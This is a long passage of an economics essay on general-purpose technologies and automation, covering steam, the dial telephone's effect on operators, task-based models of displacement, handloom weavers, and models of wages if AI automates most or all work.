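Nicholas Crafts raised a related doubt about steam in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), using growth accounting. This method multiplies the growth of an input by its share of national income and adds any gain in the efficiency of the industries that make and use it. Crafts estimated that steam added only 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, about a century after James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769. Computing and communications equipment contributed more than steam's peak contribution to American growth even before the productivity revival of the late 1990s.

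The long delay in these results, often cited as evidence that great technologies need decades to pay off, looks much more like slow improvement of steam engines than slow adaptation by their users. Factories did not need rebuilding to use steam, but early engines burned a lot of coal for the power they delivered, and water was cheaper for most purposes. Engines became economical across industry only after high-pressure designs improved. In the terms of the model, *z* was low for a long time. Growth accounting probably understates steam's full effect because it leaves out benefits that appear in other industries, such as what a manufacturer gains when railways open a distant market.

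The history of steam suggests that a technology can take a long time to pay off, but not necessarily that work must be reorganised first. Lasers are an even clearer exception. They meet all six criteria that Bekar and colleagues set for a general-purpose technology, including a wide range of uses and no close substitutes. Shops, hospitals and observatories all depend on them, yet firms fitted them into existing arrangements with little disruption. The claim that reorganisation must come first therefore holds for some general-purpose technologies but not all, and it would be useful to know whether anyone can tell which ones beforehand.

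### Can anyone draw the line in advance?

People usually call a technology "general-purpose" after its effects are clear. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a list of sixteen past examples, from the domestication of plants to the internet, including several from the twentieth century. David and Wright worried that such lists were getting too long and that "history may not have been long enough" for so many separate revolutions. If economists list a technology because it transformed the economy, it is circular to conclude from the list that such technologies transform the economy. Bekar and colleagues try to avoid this problem by defining the term by a technology's characteristics rather than its effect on growth, but they admit that there is no clear moment at which a technology qualifies. The electronic computer plainly qualified in 1990 but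 not in 1950, and the uses of computers and the internet surprised most people. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right characteristics but never became efficient enough to spread.

Baily and colleagues have tried to apply the label "general-purpose technology" to generative AI before its long-term effect on productivity is known. They contrast the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until every workplace had it, with the dynamo, which kept improving and led people to invent new products and ways of working, so the gains continued. Their three tests are wide adoption, knock-on innovation and continual improvement. In 2025 they found "substantial evidence" that generative AI passes. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence "suggestive", even though another year of it was available. None of the three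 tests covers whether firms have to reorganise to benefit, and lasers would probably pass all of them.

Whether a device is a better tool or a new technology depends on how it changes the work around it. The motor in the Taftville basement was a better steam engine, while a similar motor bolted to a lathe fifteen years later was part of a new kind of factory. Someone could have seen the difference, at least roughly, by inspecting the factory rather than the motor. Because of the shafts, machines stood in rows, large parts of the plant had to start and stop together, and buildings were narrow and tall, though the shafts were only part of the reason for that shape. Electricity could remove the reason for all of these arrangements. Steam removed the need to build beside a river, which changed where factories stood but not how people worked inside them. The laser removed no such constraint for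 most of its users.

Before adopting a new technology, a manager can ask which features of the present arrangement exist only because of a limit the technology removes. In an office, these might include the rule that one person handles a file at a time, or the weekly meeting that exists because managers cannot read everything their staff write. A firm with few such features can expect roughly the benefit the technology itself provides, but a firm with many will probably waste most of the technology's value if it keeps the old arrangement.

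This method can identify where reorganisation might raise productivity, but not by how much or when. By 1904 most engineers who discussed the subject expected unit drive to become standard for nearly all large tools, and one was "perfectly confident" that small machines would soon follow. They were right about the factory, but they could not have known that the productivity gains would come in the 1920s, after a world war, a collapse in immigration and the growth of regional power companies. David and Wright make the same point about computers. By the late 1980s computers had spread through the American economy about as far as electricity had spread through its factories around 1900. That was a fair reason not to give up on computers, but it was not a forecast. When American productivity growth did speed up in the mid-1990s, the surge lasted only about ten years.

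## What happened to workers when machines took over their tasks

Electric motors eventually let factories produce far more with the same workforce, but higher output does not show whether the people whose tasks disappeared found other work, or at what pay. Economists have studied this in single occupations, in industries and across whole countries, and many of their findings seem to disagree because they followed different people. Workers who held the affected jobs when the machine arrived often did badly, while those who started work a few years later usually found other jobs.

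### Counting tasks

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Total pay is the wage, *W*, times the number of workers, *L*. It also equals the value of everything the economy produces, *Y*, times the labour share, *s*:

*W* × *L* = *s* × *Y*

In the simplest version of the model each task takes a fixed fraction of spending, so *s* is just the share of tasks that people do. Automation lowers *s*, because machines take over some of the tasks. This is the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, so *Y* rises and people spend what they save on other things, many of which need workers. This is the productivity effect. New tasks that people do better than machines raise *s* again, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. In growth rates:

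growth in total pay = growth in output − displacement + reinstatement + two smaller terms

The two smaller terms cover shifts in spending between industries that use more or less labour, and how firms respond within existing tasks when wages change relative to the cost of machines.

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, people do 60 of them, and output is worth 1,000. The labour share, which is the part of output paid to workers, is 60 per cent, so total pay is 600. A new machine then takes over 6 tasks, and the labour share falls to 54 per cent. Output would have to grow by 11 per cent, to 1,111, for total pay to stay at 600. If the machine is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, output might grow by 2 per cent, and total pay would fall to 551. If people then take on 4 new tasks that replace old ones done by machines, the labour share rises to 58 per cent and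 total pay recovers to 592.

Workers are worst off when a machine is barely good enough to replace them, because it displaces as many people as a much better machine would but saves little money for anyone to spend elsewhere.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate these effects for the United States from data on each industry's labour share. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent, so the two almost cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 per cent a year, especially in manufacturing, while the gain from new tasks fell to 0.35 per cent. Productivity also grew more slowly, so there was less extra spending to make up the difference.

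Tasks are not observed directly in these estimates, which count as displacement any fall in an industry's labour share beyond what wages and machine prices can explain. The data would look the same if a few dominant firms had raised their profit margins, so the estimates are reliable only if margins did not change much.

### Telephone operators

Leontief used the automatic telephone exchange as an example of how output per worker can mislead. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) shows what happened to the operators, and is probably the most careful study of one machine replacing one kind of worker.

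Early telephone callers spoke to an operator, who connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In the early 1920s AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, was the country's largest employer, and about half its workers were operators. Operators made up 4 per cent of all young, white, American-born women with jobs. As many as 40 per cent of operators left each year, so many more women passed through the job than held it at any one time. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about one in seven young, white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

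Manual switching became expensive as telephone networks grew. A network of 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible connections, and one of 10,000 has about 50 million, so operators in large towns had more positions to learn and more operators handled each call. From 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended dial telephones, which let callers make their own local connections. Converting a town to dial took two or three years of preparation, though the changeover itself took only a few minutes. By 1940, 60 per cent of the company's telephones had dials.

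The regional companies that made up AT&T chose their own dates, so similar towns could switch years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, another mill town ten miles away, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 cities that switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that had not. They left out cities of more than 100,000 people because those usually switched in stages. A city's size predicted the switch far better than anything about its workers, which makes it less likely that AT&T automated where women could easily find other jobs.

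After a city switched to automatic telephone exchanges, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. But the share of young women in work did not change. Other occupations grew by about as much as telephone work shrank.

| Change after a city switched to dial (white, American-born women with jobs) | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share working as telephone operators | −1.88 points | −1.16 points |
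| Share working as typists, stenographers or secretaries | +0.49 points | +0.55 points |
| Share working in restaurants | +1.20 points | +0.44 points |
| Typical pay of the occupations they held | −1.9% | −0.2% |

The women in their early twenties mostly moved into office jobs that paid about the same, while the teenagers more often took lower-paid jobs waiting tables.

The estimated effect on young women's total employment is imprecise. The switch to dial lowered the share of all young women, including those without jobs, who worked as operators by 0.66 percentage points. The estimated change in the share with any job was +0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.43. So young women's total employment probably did not fall by as much as their telephone work did, but it could have.

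Feigenbaum and Gross then ask why employment held up, and answer partly by ruling out explanations. Wages did not fall noticeably, though the 1940 census figures are too rough to rule out a change of 10 per cent either way. Young women did not push other groups out of office or restaurant work. Cheaper telephone service cannot be the reason either. Companies usually raised their charges when they introduced dial, and dial saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone, so the productivity effect in the task model was tiny.

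Most of the growth in secretarial work came from new uses for labour, in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross found no such pattern for waitresses, whose jobs were nearly all in restaurants and hotels. The working-paper version, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020), also reported more newspaper advertisements for office and restaurant jobs after a city switched.

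The recovery did not happen everywhere. Young women's employment fell after the switch in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly hired men, and in cities where the Great Depression hit hardest.

The women who were operators when their city switched had a harder time. Historical researchers have long struggled to trace women from one census to the next because they changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to link about 27,000 operators across ten years. They compared each one with working women of similar age and family circumstances in her own neighbourhood, and with operators in cities that had not switched.

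Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be working as operators, a fall of about a third. Few found other work at the telephone company. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women who kept working were about 10 points more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation than operating, and on average their occupations paid 5 or 6 per cent less than they otherwise would have. Older operators were also more likely to have moved away.

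These averages understate the harm to women who had meant to stay, because most operators would have left within ten years anyway. Among 78 displaced operators in two cities surveyed by the government, 18 were back at the telephone company a year later, 33 had jobs elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and private switchboards, and 27 had no job.

### New kinds of work since 1940

The secretaries in doctors' offices are one example of a broader change. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared the lists of job titles that the US Census Bureau has used since 1940 to classify people's answers about their work. They estimate that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had a kind of job that was not on the 1940 list.

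New job titles often appear when an invention helps people in an occupation produce something new or better, and appear more slowly in occupations whose tasks inventors have automated. Autor, Chin and colleagues show this by matching the text of patents to descriptions of what each occupation produces and what its workers do. Both kinds of invention can affect the same occupation at once. They also find that automation has reduced the demand for labour more strongly since 1980 than before, while the boost to demand from inventions that help workers has not grown. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate, which uses quite different data, agrees with this.

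From 1940 to 1980, much new work was in middle-wage factory and clerical jobs. Since then it has been mainly in well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, in poorly paid services. Someone who lost a middle-wage job in the 1990s was therefore less likely to find a new kind of work at the same pay level.

The 60 per cent figure is easy to misread, because a new job title can record a speciality that has grown large enough to count rather than one that did not exist before. American statistical agencies did not recognise "sommelier" as an occupation before 2010, according to Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement*, but restaurants had employed people to choose and serve wine for much longer. The figure also does not show that new work appears because old work has gone. Many of the new jobs come from rising incomes and people living longer, and might have appeared without any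 automation.

### Why jobs rose and then fell in textiles, steel and cars

Automation sometimes adds jobs in the industry that automates. In the nineteenth century output per worker in American cotton mills grew nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills hired more workers. Employment later fell, and weaving mills went from more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Steel employment also rose and then fell, dropping from over 500,000 to 100,000 in those years, and car employment did the same with a later peak. Productivity rose throughout, so it can't by itself explain both the rise and the fall in jobs.

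Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, explains the reversal by the elasticity of demand, which falls as a product gets cheaper. People have many uses for cloth and value some more than others. Someone might pay almost anything for a first shirt but buy curtains only if cloth is cheap. When cloth is expensive, there are many uses people can't yet afford, so a small price cut brings in a lot of new buyers. Once cloth is cheap, people already have most of what they want, and further cuts add little demand.

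Suppose people have uses for 100 yards of cloth a day, and the value of those uses is spread evenly from nothing to $10 a yard. Each worker is paid $10 a day, and the price of a yard is that wage divided by the number of yards a worker makes in a day.

| Yards per worker per day | Price per yard | Yards sold | Workers needed | Elasticity of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | $8 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
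| 2 | $5 | 50 | 25 | 1 |
| 5 | $2 | 80 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 10 | $1 | 90 | 9 | 0.11 |

Employment peaks where the elasticity passes through one, although the looms improve in the same way all along.

Bessen's estimates for the real industries follow this course. The elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. With these elasticities the model reproduces more than a century of employment in each industry quite closely, until imports cut American jobs in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995. The estimates are very rough, as Bessen says, and a smooth curve with a few adjustable numbers will usually fit data that change smoothly. But the explanation accounts for why cotton employment peaked nearly a century before car employment, which is hard to explain by anything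 that affected all of manufacturing at once.

Textile workers lost jobs when people stopped wanting much more cloth, whereas horses were replaced while demand for pulling power was still growing. Bessen's model does not cover horses, because it assumes that every yard of cloth still takes some human work.

### Jobs across whole economies

Autor and Salomons found in a study of 19 rich countries that employment fell in industries that became more productive but grew overall. They estimated that when output per worker in an industry rises by 10 per cent, employment there falls by about 2.5 per cent. When output per worker rises by 10 per cent in all the other industries, employment in that industry grows by between 3 and 6 per cent over the next few years, as customers with more to spend buy more from it.

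The job gains and losses nearly cancel out. In the strictest version of Autor and Salomons's calculation, a 10 per cent rise in productivity everywhere goes with about 1 per cent more employment, which is too small to distinguish from zero. They conclude that productivity hardly affects the number of jobs, which mainly followed population over the 37 years they studied.

The kind of work changed much more than the number of jobs. As factories became more productive, workers moved into health, education, finance, catering and cleaning. These industries employ many people with degrees and many with little schooling, but fewer in between. A count of jobs doesn't show this shift or what the jobs pay. Autor and Salomons note that the real earnings of less educated workers fell sharply over two or three decades in Germany, the United States and Britain, even though there were fewer of these workers.

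This method cannot separate the effect of machines from other causes of higher output per worker, such as a firm moving its most labour-intensive work abroad or closing its worst plant. Employment is also part of the productivity figure, so an error in counting workers can create a false link between productivity and employment. Autor and Salomons checked for this with a measure that avoids the problem, and found a smaller loss of jobs in the industry itself and a larger gain overall. If anything, their main estimate seems too pessimistic for the period it covers, which ended in 2007.

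### Why the same automation raised pay in one job and cut it in another

Around 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both spent most of their time on rule-based work, which computers do well. By 2018, accounting clerks' wages had risen by 39 per cent and their numbers had fallen by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages had fallen by 13 per cent and their numbers had risen by 175 per cent.

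Autor and Thompson attribute the difference in pay between accounting and warehouse clerks to which tasks computers took over. Accounting software did the filing and the arithmetic. The remaining clerks spent their time reconciling accounts that did not match, which takes training, so fewer people qualified and employers paid more. In warehouses, scanners and stock systems did the tracking and pricing, which had been the skilled part of the job. Clerks were left to count and shelve, which almost anyone could do, so more people competed for the work and pay fell.

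In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, automation changes how much work employers need people to do. Autor and Thompson add that it also changes how many people are able to do the remaining work. A change in the amount of work tends to move an occupation's wages and employment in the same direction, while a change in how many people qualify moves them in opposite directions.

To test the idea, Autor and Thompson compared 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by the rarity of the words used to describe tasks, on the theory that specialised tasks need rarer words. When the expertise of an occupation's tasks rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 per cent, and employment tended to fall.

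Rare words are an imperfect sign of skill, since a job description can be full of jargon just because it is fashionable. The study also compares occupations that differed in other ways. Online shopping greatly increased the number of warehouses in these years, which would have raised the number of inventory clerks regardless of how their tasks changed. But it would not explain the more surprising finding, that their pay fell.

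How a machine affects a worker depends largely on whether it takes over the easy or the hard part of the job. When it takes over the easy part, the remaining work requires more expertise, and a worker who can do only the easy part may lose the job even if average pay in the occupation rises. The average wage of accounting clerks rose partly because less qualified clerks had left the occupation.

### Handloom weavers and half a century of slow wage growth

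British cotton weavers went through a boom and a collapse. Mechanical spinning, which spread from the 1770s, made yarn cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand. Historians usually estimate that the number of handloom cotton weavers had grown to about 240,000 by 1820. Like the horses that carried goods to railway stations, they did well because a machine had transformed the step before theirs.

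Power looms then took over the weaving. Britain had about 14,000 of them in 1820 and 100,000 in 1833. Handloom weavers' weekly earnings fell from about 20 shillings in 1806 to about 6 by 1830. Only about 43,000 handloom weavers were left by 1850, and by 1860 the trade had almost disappeared.

Most of that fall in pay came before power looms were common. Earnings had already dropped to around 8 shillings by 1820, when handlooms still far outnumbered power looms. Plain cotton weaving was quick to learn, and soldiers returning from the Napoleonic Wars, Irish migrants and displaced farm workers crowded into it. Autor and Thompson present the weavers as skilled artisans whose expertise lost its value, which fits those who made fancy cloth better than the majority. The power loom ended a trade that was already overcrowded, and the weavers' low pay probably delayed the loom's adoption, much as cheap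 horses delayed the tractor in the American South.

The weavers were an extreme case in a bad period for British workers. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. In Allen's account, the new machines made capital scarce and profitable, so most of the early gains went to profits. Owners reinvested those profits, and once there was enough capital for the new methods, wages rose with output.

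Economists dispute both the size of the pause in wage growth and its cause. The historian Gregory Clark's wage series shows more growth before 1840 than Allen's does. Twenty years of war, a rapidly growing population and duties on imported grain also held down living standards, and would have done so even without power looms. Still, most estimates show wages lagging well behind output for several decades. The better jobs that displaced workers are said to have found in the end usually went to their children. A weaver who was 25 in 1815 would have been 50 by the time wages began to rise quickly.

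### Which institutions changed who lost

The losses in these cases depended partly on rules unrelated to the machines. The evidence on how much these rules mattered is weaker than the evidence on jobs, because few researchers have tried to measure it.

Schooling probably helped women who might have become telephone operators move into office work instead. American women born in 1890 had just over eight years of education on average, and those born in 1925 had nearly eleven. Typists, like operators, needed to spell and follow written instructions. But schooling was rising all over the country, and Feigenbaum and Gross compare cities in the same years, so their method removes any effect that schooling had everywhere. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but their method can't test it.

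Employers' hiring rules limited who could make that move. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940, so the women who adjusted smoothly in the data were white and American-born. Some employers refused to hire married women or dismissed women who married. This may partly explain why operators over 25 so often stopped working, though Feigenbaum and Gross do not measure the effect.

Regulators influenced who received the gains from automation. Telephone companies needed permission from local authorities to raise their rates, and they cited the cost of dial equipment in their requests. Refusing would have passed more of the savings to callers, but might also have delayed the equipment's installation.

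Unions have sometimes won compensation for their own members. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the American West Coast accepted new cargo-handling machinery in return for employer payments into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The agreement covered registered dockworkers but did much less for casual ones. Telephone operators had no such agreement because company-run unions had replaced their independent ones by the early 1920s. Cities whose operators had organised by 1920 were somewhat more likely to get dial telephones. This could mean that unions hastened automation, but the link disappears in some versions of the analysis.

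British governments mostly declined to help the handloom weavers. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for them in 1808 and again in the 1830s. In 1841 a royal commission also advised against regulating their pay, though its recommendations included cheaper food and more schooling. A minimum wage might have protected the weavers who kept their jobs, but it would also have made power looms more attractive and might have ended the trade sooner. Nobody can tell from the British case alone whether it would have helped, because no comparable region tried one.

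The evidence for public relief and help with finding work is stronger, though it concerns job loss in general rather than automation. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau and colleagues, 2023) followed workers who lost jobs in large layoffs in seven European countries, using the same method in each. Workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much of their earnings as those in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because fewer of them found another job. Denmark and Sweden spend heavily on retraining and placement, but they also differ from southern Europe in other ways, such as how quickly firms hire. The comparison therefore shows that losses as large as southern Europe's are not inevitable, but not which policy prevents them.

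The state of the wider economy may have mattered as much as any rule. Automating the telephone exchange did reduce young women's employment in the cities where the Depression was worst. This is one of the few results that come from comparing places with the same machine under different conditions. Employers find new uses for people when they expect to sell more, so a government that keeps spending up in a slump improves displaced workers' chances even without a policy on machines.

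In the 1960s, a US commission on automation concluded that automation did not threaten employment. According to a 1966 newspaper report that Autor and Salomons quote, it still recommended a guaranteed minimum income for every family, government jobs for people who could not find others, and two years of free college. Congress never adopted the minimum income or the job guarantee. Employment kept growing, so the country did not find out how it would have managed without those programs if automation had reduced it.

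### Some tasks, but never nearly all

The 1950 US census listed 271 occupations. Bessen found that most still existed in some form in 2010, and that only one, the elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. Others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a different technology replaced it, as with telegraph operators.

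The count understates the harm automation did to workers, because an occupation stays on the list even if only a few thousand people still do it. Telephone operators stayed on it after most of the young women who did the job had gone. But the count does show that machines have usually taken over some of an occupation's tasks and left the rest to people. After a city switched to dial, operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. Weaving machines still needed someone to mind them, and people who used accounting software still had to deal with the accounts that did not balance.

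Every study here measures what happens when machines take over part of the work and plenty remains that only people can do. This is true even of the tractor, because the farm workers whose labour it saved went to factories and offices that could not run without people. The reinstatement effect depends on such work remaining, because an employer who thinks of a new task for people will hire them only if a machine cannot do it more cheaply from the start.

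For this reason, Bessen limited the 2019 forecast to the next ten or twenty years, expecting AI to automate parts of most jobs but few whole occupations, so that demand would decide whether employment rose or fell. If machines do all of a job, Bessen points out, demand for its output no longer affects how many people do it. None of the machines in this record came close to doing that across the economy; the dial exchange, for example, automated connecting telephone calls but not typing letters or waiting on tables.

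## Are human workers in the position of the horse?

Written out in steps, the replacement claim is an argument with three premises:

1. AI systems and robots will be able to do everything that employers pay people to do, including jobs that nobody has thought of yet.
2. Buyers will rarely mind whether a person or a machine did the work.
3. An hour of machine work will cost less than a person has to earn in an hour to cover the cost of living.

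If all three premises are true, no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs, which is too little to live on. All three were true of most working horses in the United States by the early 1940s, with engines in place of AI. Most objections are to the premise that machines will be able to do everything or the premise that buyers will not mind. The premise about the cost of living is harder to judge than it looks, because machines that lower people's wages also lower the prices of what they buy.

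### What machines could not do

In *What would “peak human” look like?*, the Berkeley economist DeLong (2015) argues that two centuries of engines did workers little lasting harm because, until recently, every machine needed someone to steer it. Tractors had no similar need for horses. Like Leontief before him, DeLong fears that computers are now taking over the steering as well.

Lists of what machines cannot do have gone out of date. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, pointed out that the machines of the Industrial Revolution could not reason, read, hear or make snap decisions, and expected later machines to do all of these in at least some settings. In the same year Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, argued that people had the advantage in common sense, working out how to reach a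 goal, having useful new ideas and handling objects. They wrote that no robot could clear a table as well as a restaurant busboy. They thought, correctly, that machines were unlikely to take over from human labour within ten years.

By late 2026 the mental part of their list looked weak. AI agents were planning and carrying out long tasks with little direction, and mathematicians and programmers were getting useful new ideas from AI. Reliability was more of a problem, since the same system could do a task well and then get a slightly different version of it wrong. Somebody has to check the work wherever an error would be expensive, and checking costs money.

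The physical part of the list has held up better, and restaurants still pay people to clear tables. But such a gap can close, as it did with the tractor. The Fordson could not weed between rows of corn, so farmers still needed horses for that job until the Farmall could do it.

### Jobs that do not exist yet

Even if machines did all of today's work, people might still have new kinds of work to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks offset automation almost exactly for forty years after 1947. They also argue that the process partly corrects itself, because cheap labour gives firms a reason to invent new uses for it. Mokyr and colleagues note that nobody in the nineteenth century predicted personal fashion consultants or cyber security experts.

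Horses also got new jobs, on the omnibuses and in the station yards, until a single kind of machine could do both the old jobs and the new ones. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) explains how the same thing could happen to people if AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do every task people can. It breaks jobs down into small tasks, such as reading a result or deciding whether to try again, so that a new job is only a new combination of old tasks. Writing instructions for AI models was a new occupation a few years ago, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it. A machine that could do each of these tasks could do the new job as soon as it existed.

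So it matters whether the tasks people can do have a maximum difficulty. Korinek and Suh leave both possibilities open. Human brains have finite computing capacity, which suggests a limit. Without a limit, some harder task always remains for people, and wages can rise forever as long as automation does not outpace the building of new machines.

Their model also shows what can happen to pay as more tasks are automated. Output needs many different tasks, and doing more of one adds little without more of the others. People can do every task, and machines can do the simpler ones. The table applies their formula to an economy in which machines can do ten times as much work as people, with output and pay both set at 1 when nothing is automated.

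| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Pay per worker | Share of output paid as wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises pay at first, because the tasks that only people can do limit how much can be produced. Pay peaks when machines can do about 70 per cent of tasks. After that, people crowd into the few tasks left, and pay drops quickly. Someone studying this economy at the peak would find that machines had taken over most tasks and that workers had never been better paid, but could not tell from these facts that pay was about to fall.

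Wages also depend on the speed of automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, if machines take over all tasks within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If the takeover takes five years, wages collapse after about three. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages fall and then start to recover around the ninth year, once owners have built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

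Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, found that the final wage in the model depends on an arbitrary choice about how to extend today's economy to full automation. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the choice. An equally reasonable choice could put the final wage far higher. The model is therefore good evidence that pay can rise for a long time and then fall, but it can't show that pay must fall, or how far.

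### Comparative advantage and the horse

Economists most often object to the analogy by appealing to comparative advantage, an argument that does not depend on any list of abilities. Mokyr and colleagues call it "nonsensical" to imagine machines with an absolute and a comparative advantage over people in all activities. They are right about the logic, since even someone who is worse than a machine at everything is less bad at some things than at others.

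DeLong replied that anyone could have written the same about horses a century earlier. A horse that ploughed an acre to free the tractor for haulage also had a comparative advantage, but its work stopped covering its upkeep. Matthew Barnett makes the same point about wages in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). Comparative advantage ensures that both sides gain something from dividing up the work, but that gain may not be enough to live on.

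Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that people would not even keep some tasks to themselves in "bottleneck" work, the work that is essential for growth. Restrepo's possible examples are growing food, producing energy and advancing science. Suppose machines do some of these essential tasks and people do the rest. The number of machines keeps growing but the number of people does not, so the human tasks hold everything else back and become more and more expensive. Eventually it becomes worthwhile to use machines for those tasks too.

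People may keep to themselves the work that the economy can grow without, perhaps including hospitality, crafts, design and academic economics. Fortune (2026) reported this as a finding that most jobs are not important enough to automate. This is less reassuring than it sounds, since in Restrepo's model such work stays human only because it pays less than the machines would cost.

### Pay when machines can do everything

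The simplest case of full automation has a formula:

*Y* = *A* × *L* + *B* × *K*

Suppose 100 workers each add $200 of output a day and each machine adds $50, however many workers and machines there are. Without machines, output is $20,000 a day and workers get all of it. With 400 machines, output is $40,000 and workers get half. With 40,000 machines, output is just over $2 million and workers get about 1 per cent. But in a competitive market each worker still earns $200 a day, because another worker would still add $200.

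Workers here fare far better than the horse did. Their share of income almost disappears and their wages stop growing, but their wages do not fall. *A* is also more than what someone could make with bare hands, since, as Trammell points out, people would go on using tools. Trammell compares the arrival of human-like robots to a rise in population. If a country doubles both its people and its equipment, pay stays about the same. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, are more optimistic. They show that, under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology is unlikely to lower wages for all workers, and that average wages rise if machines and other investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have. The usual reasoning is that people can build more machines but not more workers, so workers are the scarce input and gain in the long run.

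Restrepo interprets the constant *A* in terms of computing power. Once AI can do a person's work, that person's labour is worth the computing power AI would need to do it. At full automation, pay settles at the value of that computing power and stays there while the rest of the economy grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations a second. On these figures, that capacity equalled between ten thousand and a million brains, so human labour would still have been worth a lot. But AI does not have to copy a brain to do the same work. A chip adds two numbers in one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions.

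Walking and seeing feel easy to people but need enormous amounts of computation. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* shows that if physical tasks cost enough to automate, people could keep doing them for a very long time, and wages would still make up a share of national income.

Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot make workers as a whole poorer than they would be without it. If it did, they could set up a zone without AI and earn what they had earned before. The argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land or energy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, also point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers are somewhere in between. In the table above, pay is the same at 0 and 100 per cent automation, but a worker who starts at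 70 per cent loses nearly four fifths of their pay by the time automation is complete.

### From 40 dollars an hour to 4

A job that takes ten hours of work at $40 an hour costs $400. If AI learns to do nine of those hours of work at $4 an hour, the job costs $76, of which $40 still goes to a person. If customers then buy ten times as many of these jobs, which takes an elasticity of demand of about 1.4, people work as many hours as before and are in the position of the driver rather than the horse.

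DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey's suggestion that workers ask themselves, "Are you coal, or are you a horse?" Engines need coal, so better engines can raise the demand for it. DeLong adds that the steam engine would have made a horse breeder poor. That is true of the petrol engine but not of steam, since the number of horses grew throughout the railway century.

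If AI learns to do the tenth hour as well, the job costs $40, and nobody will pay a person more than $4 an hour for any part of it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) gets the same result from a model of a whole economy, in which people's wage equals the price of the AI as long as firms use both for the same work.

How this affects the worker depends on whether AI does other jobs too. If other trades still need people, a worker who earned $40 an hour might move to one that pays $25. If AI does all work for a tenth of what it used to cost, the worker can earn only $4 an hour in any job, but prices fall too. If labour was the only cost of the goods that $40 used to buy, they now cost $4, and the worker can buy as much as before. Trammell thinks people without training in economics often miss this when they ask who would hire them if a robot could do their job for a kilowatt-hour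 of electricity.

Restrepo's model gives the same result. If AI comes to need only a tenth as much computing power as before for every kind of work, an hour of human work saves only a tenth as much computing power, but each unit of computing power produces ten times as much, so the hour is worth the same. But if AI becomes ten times more efficient in only one trade, pay in that trade falls by about 90 per cent.

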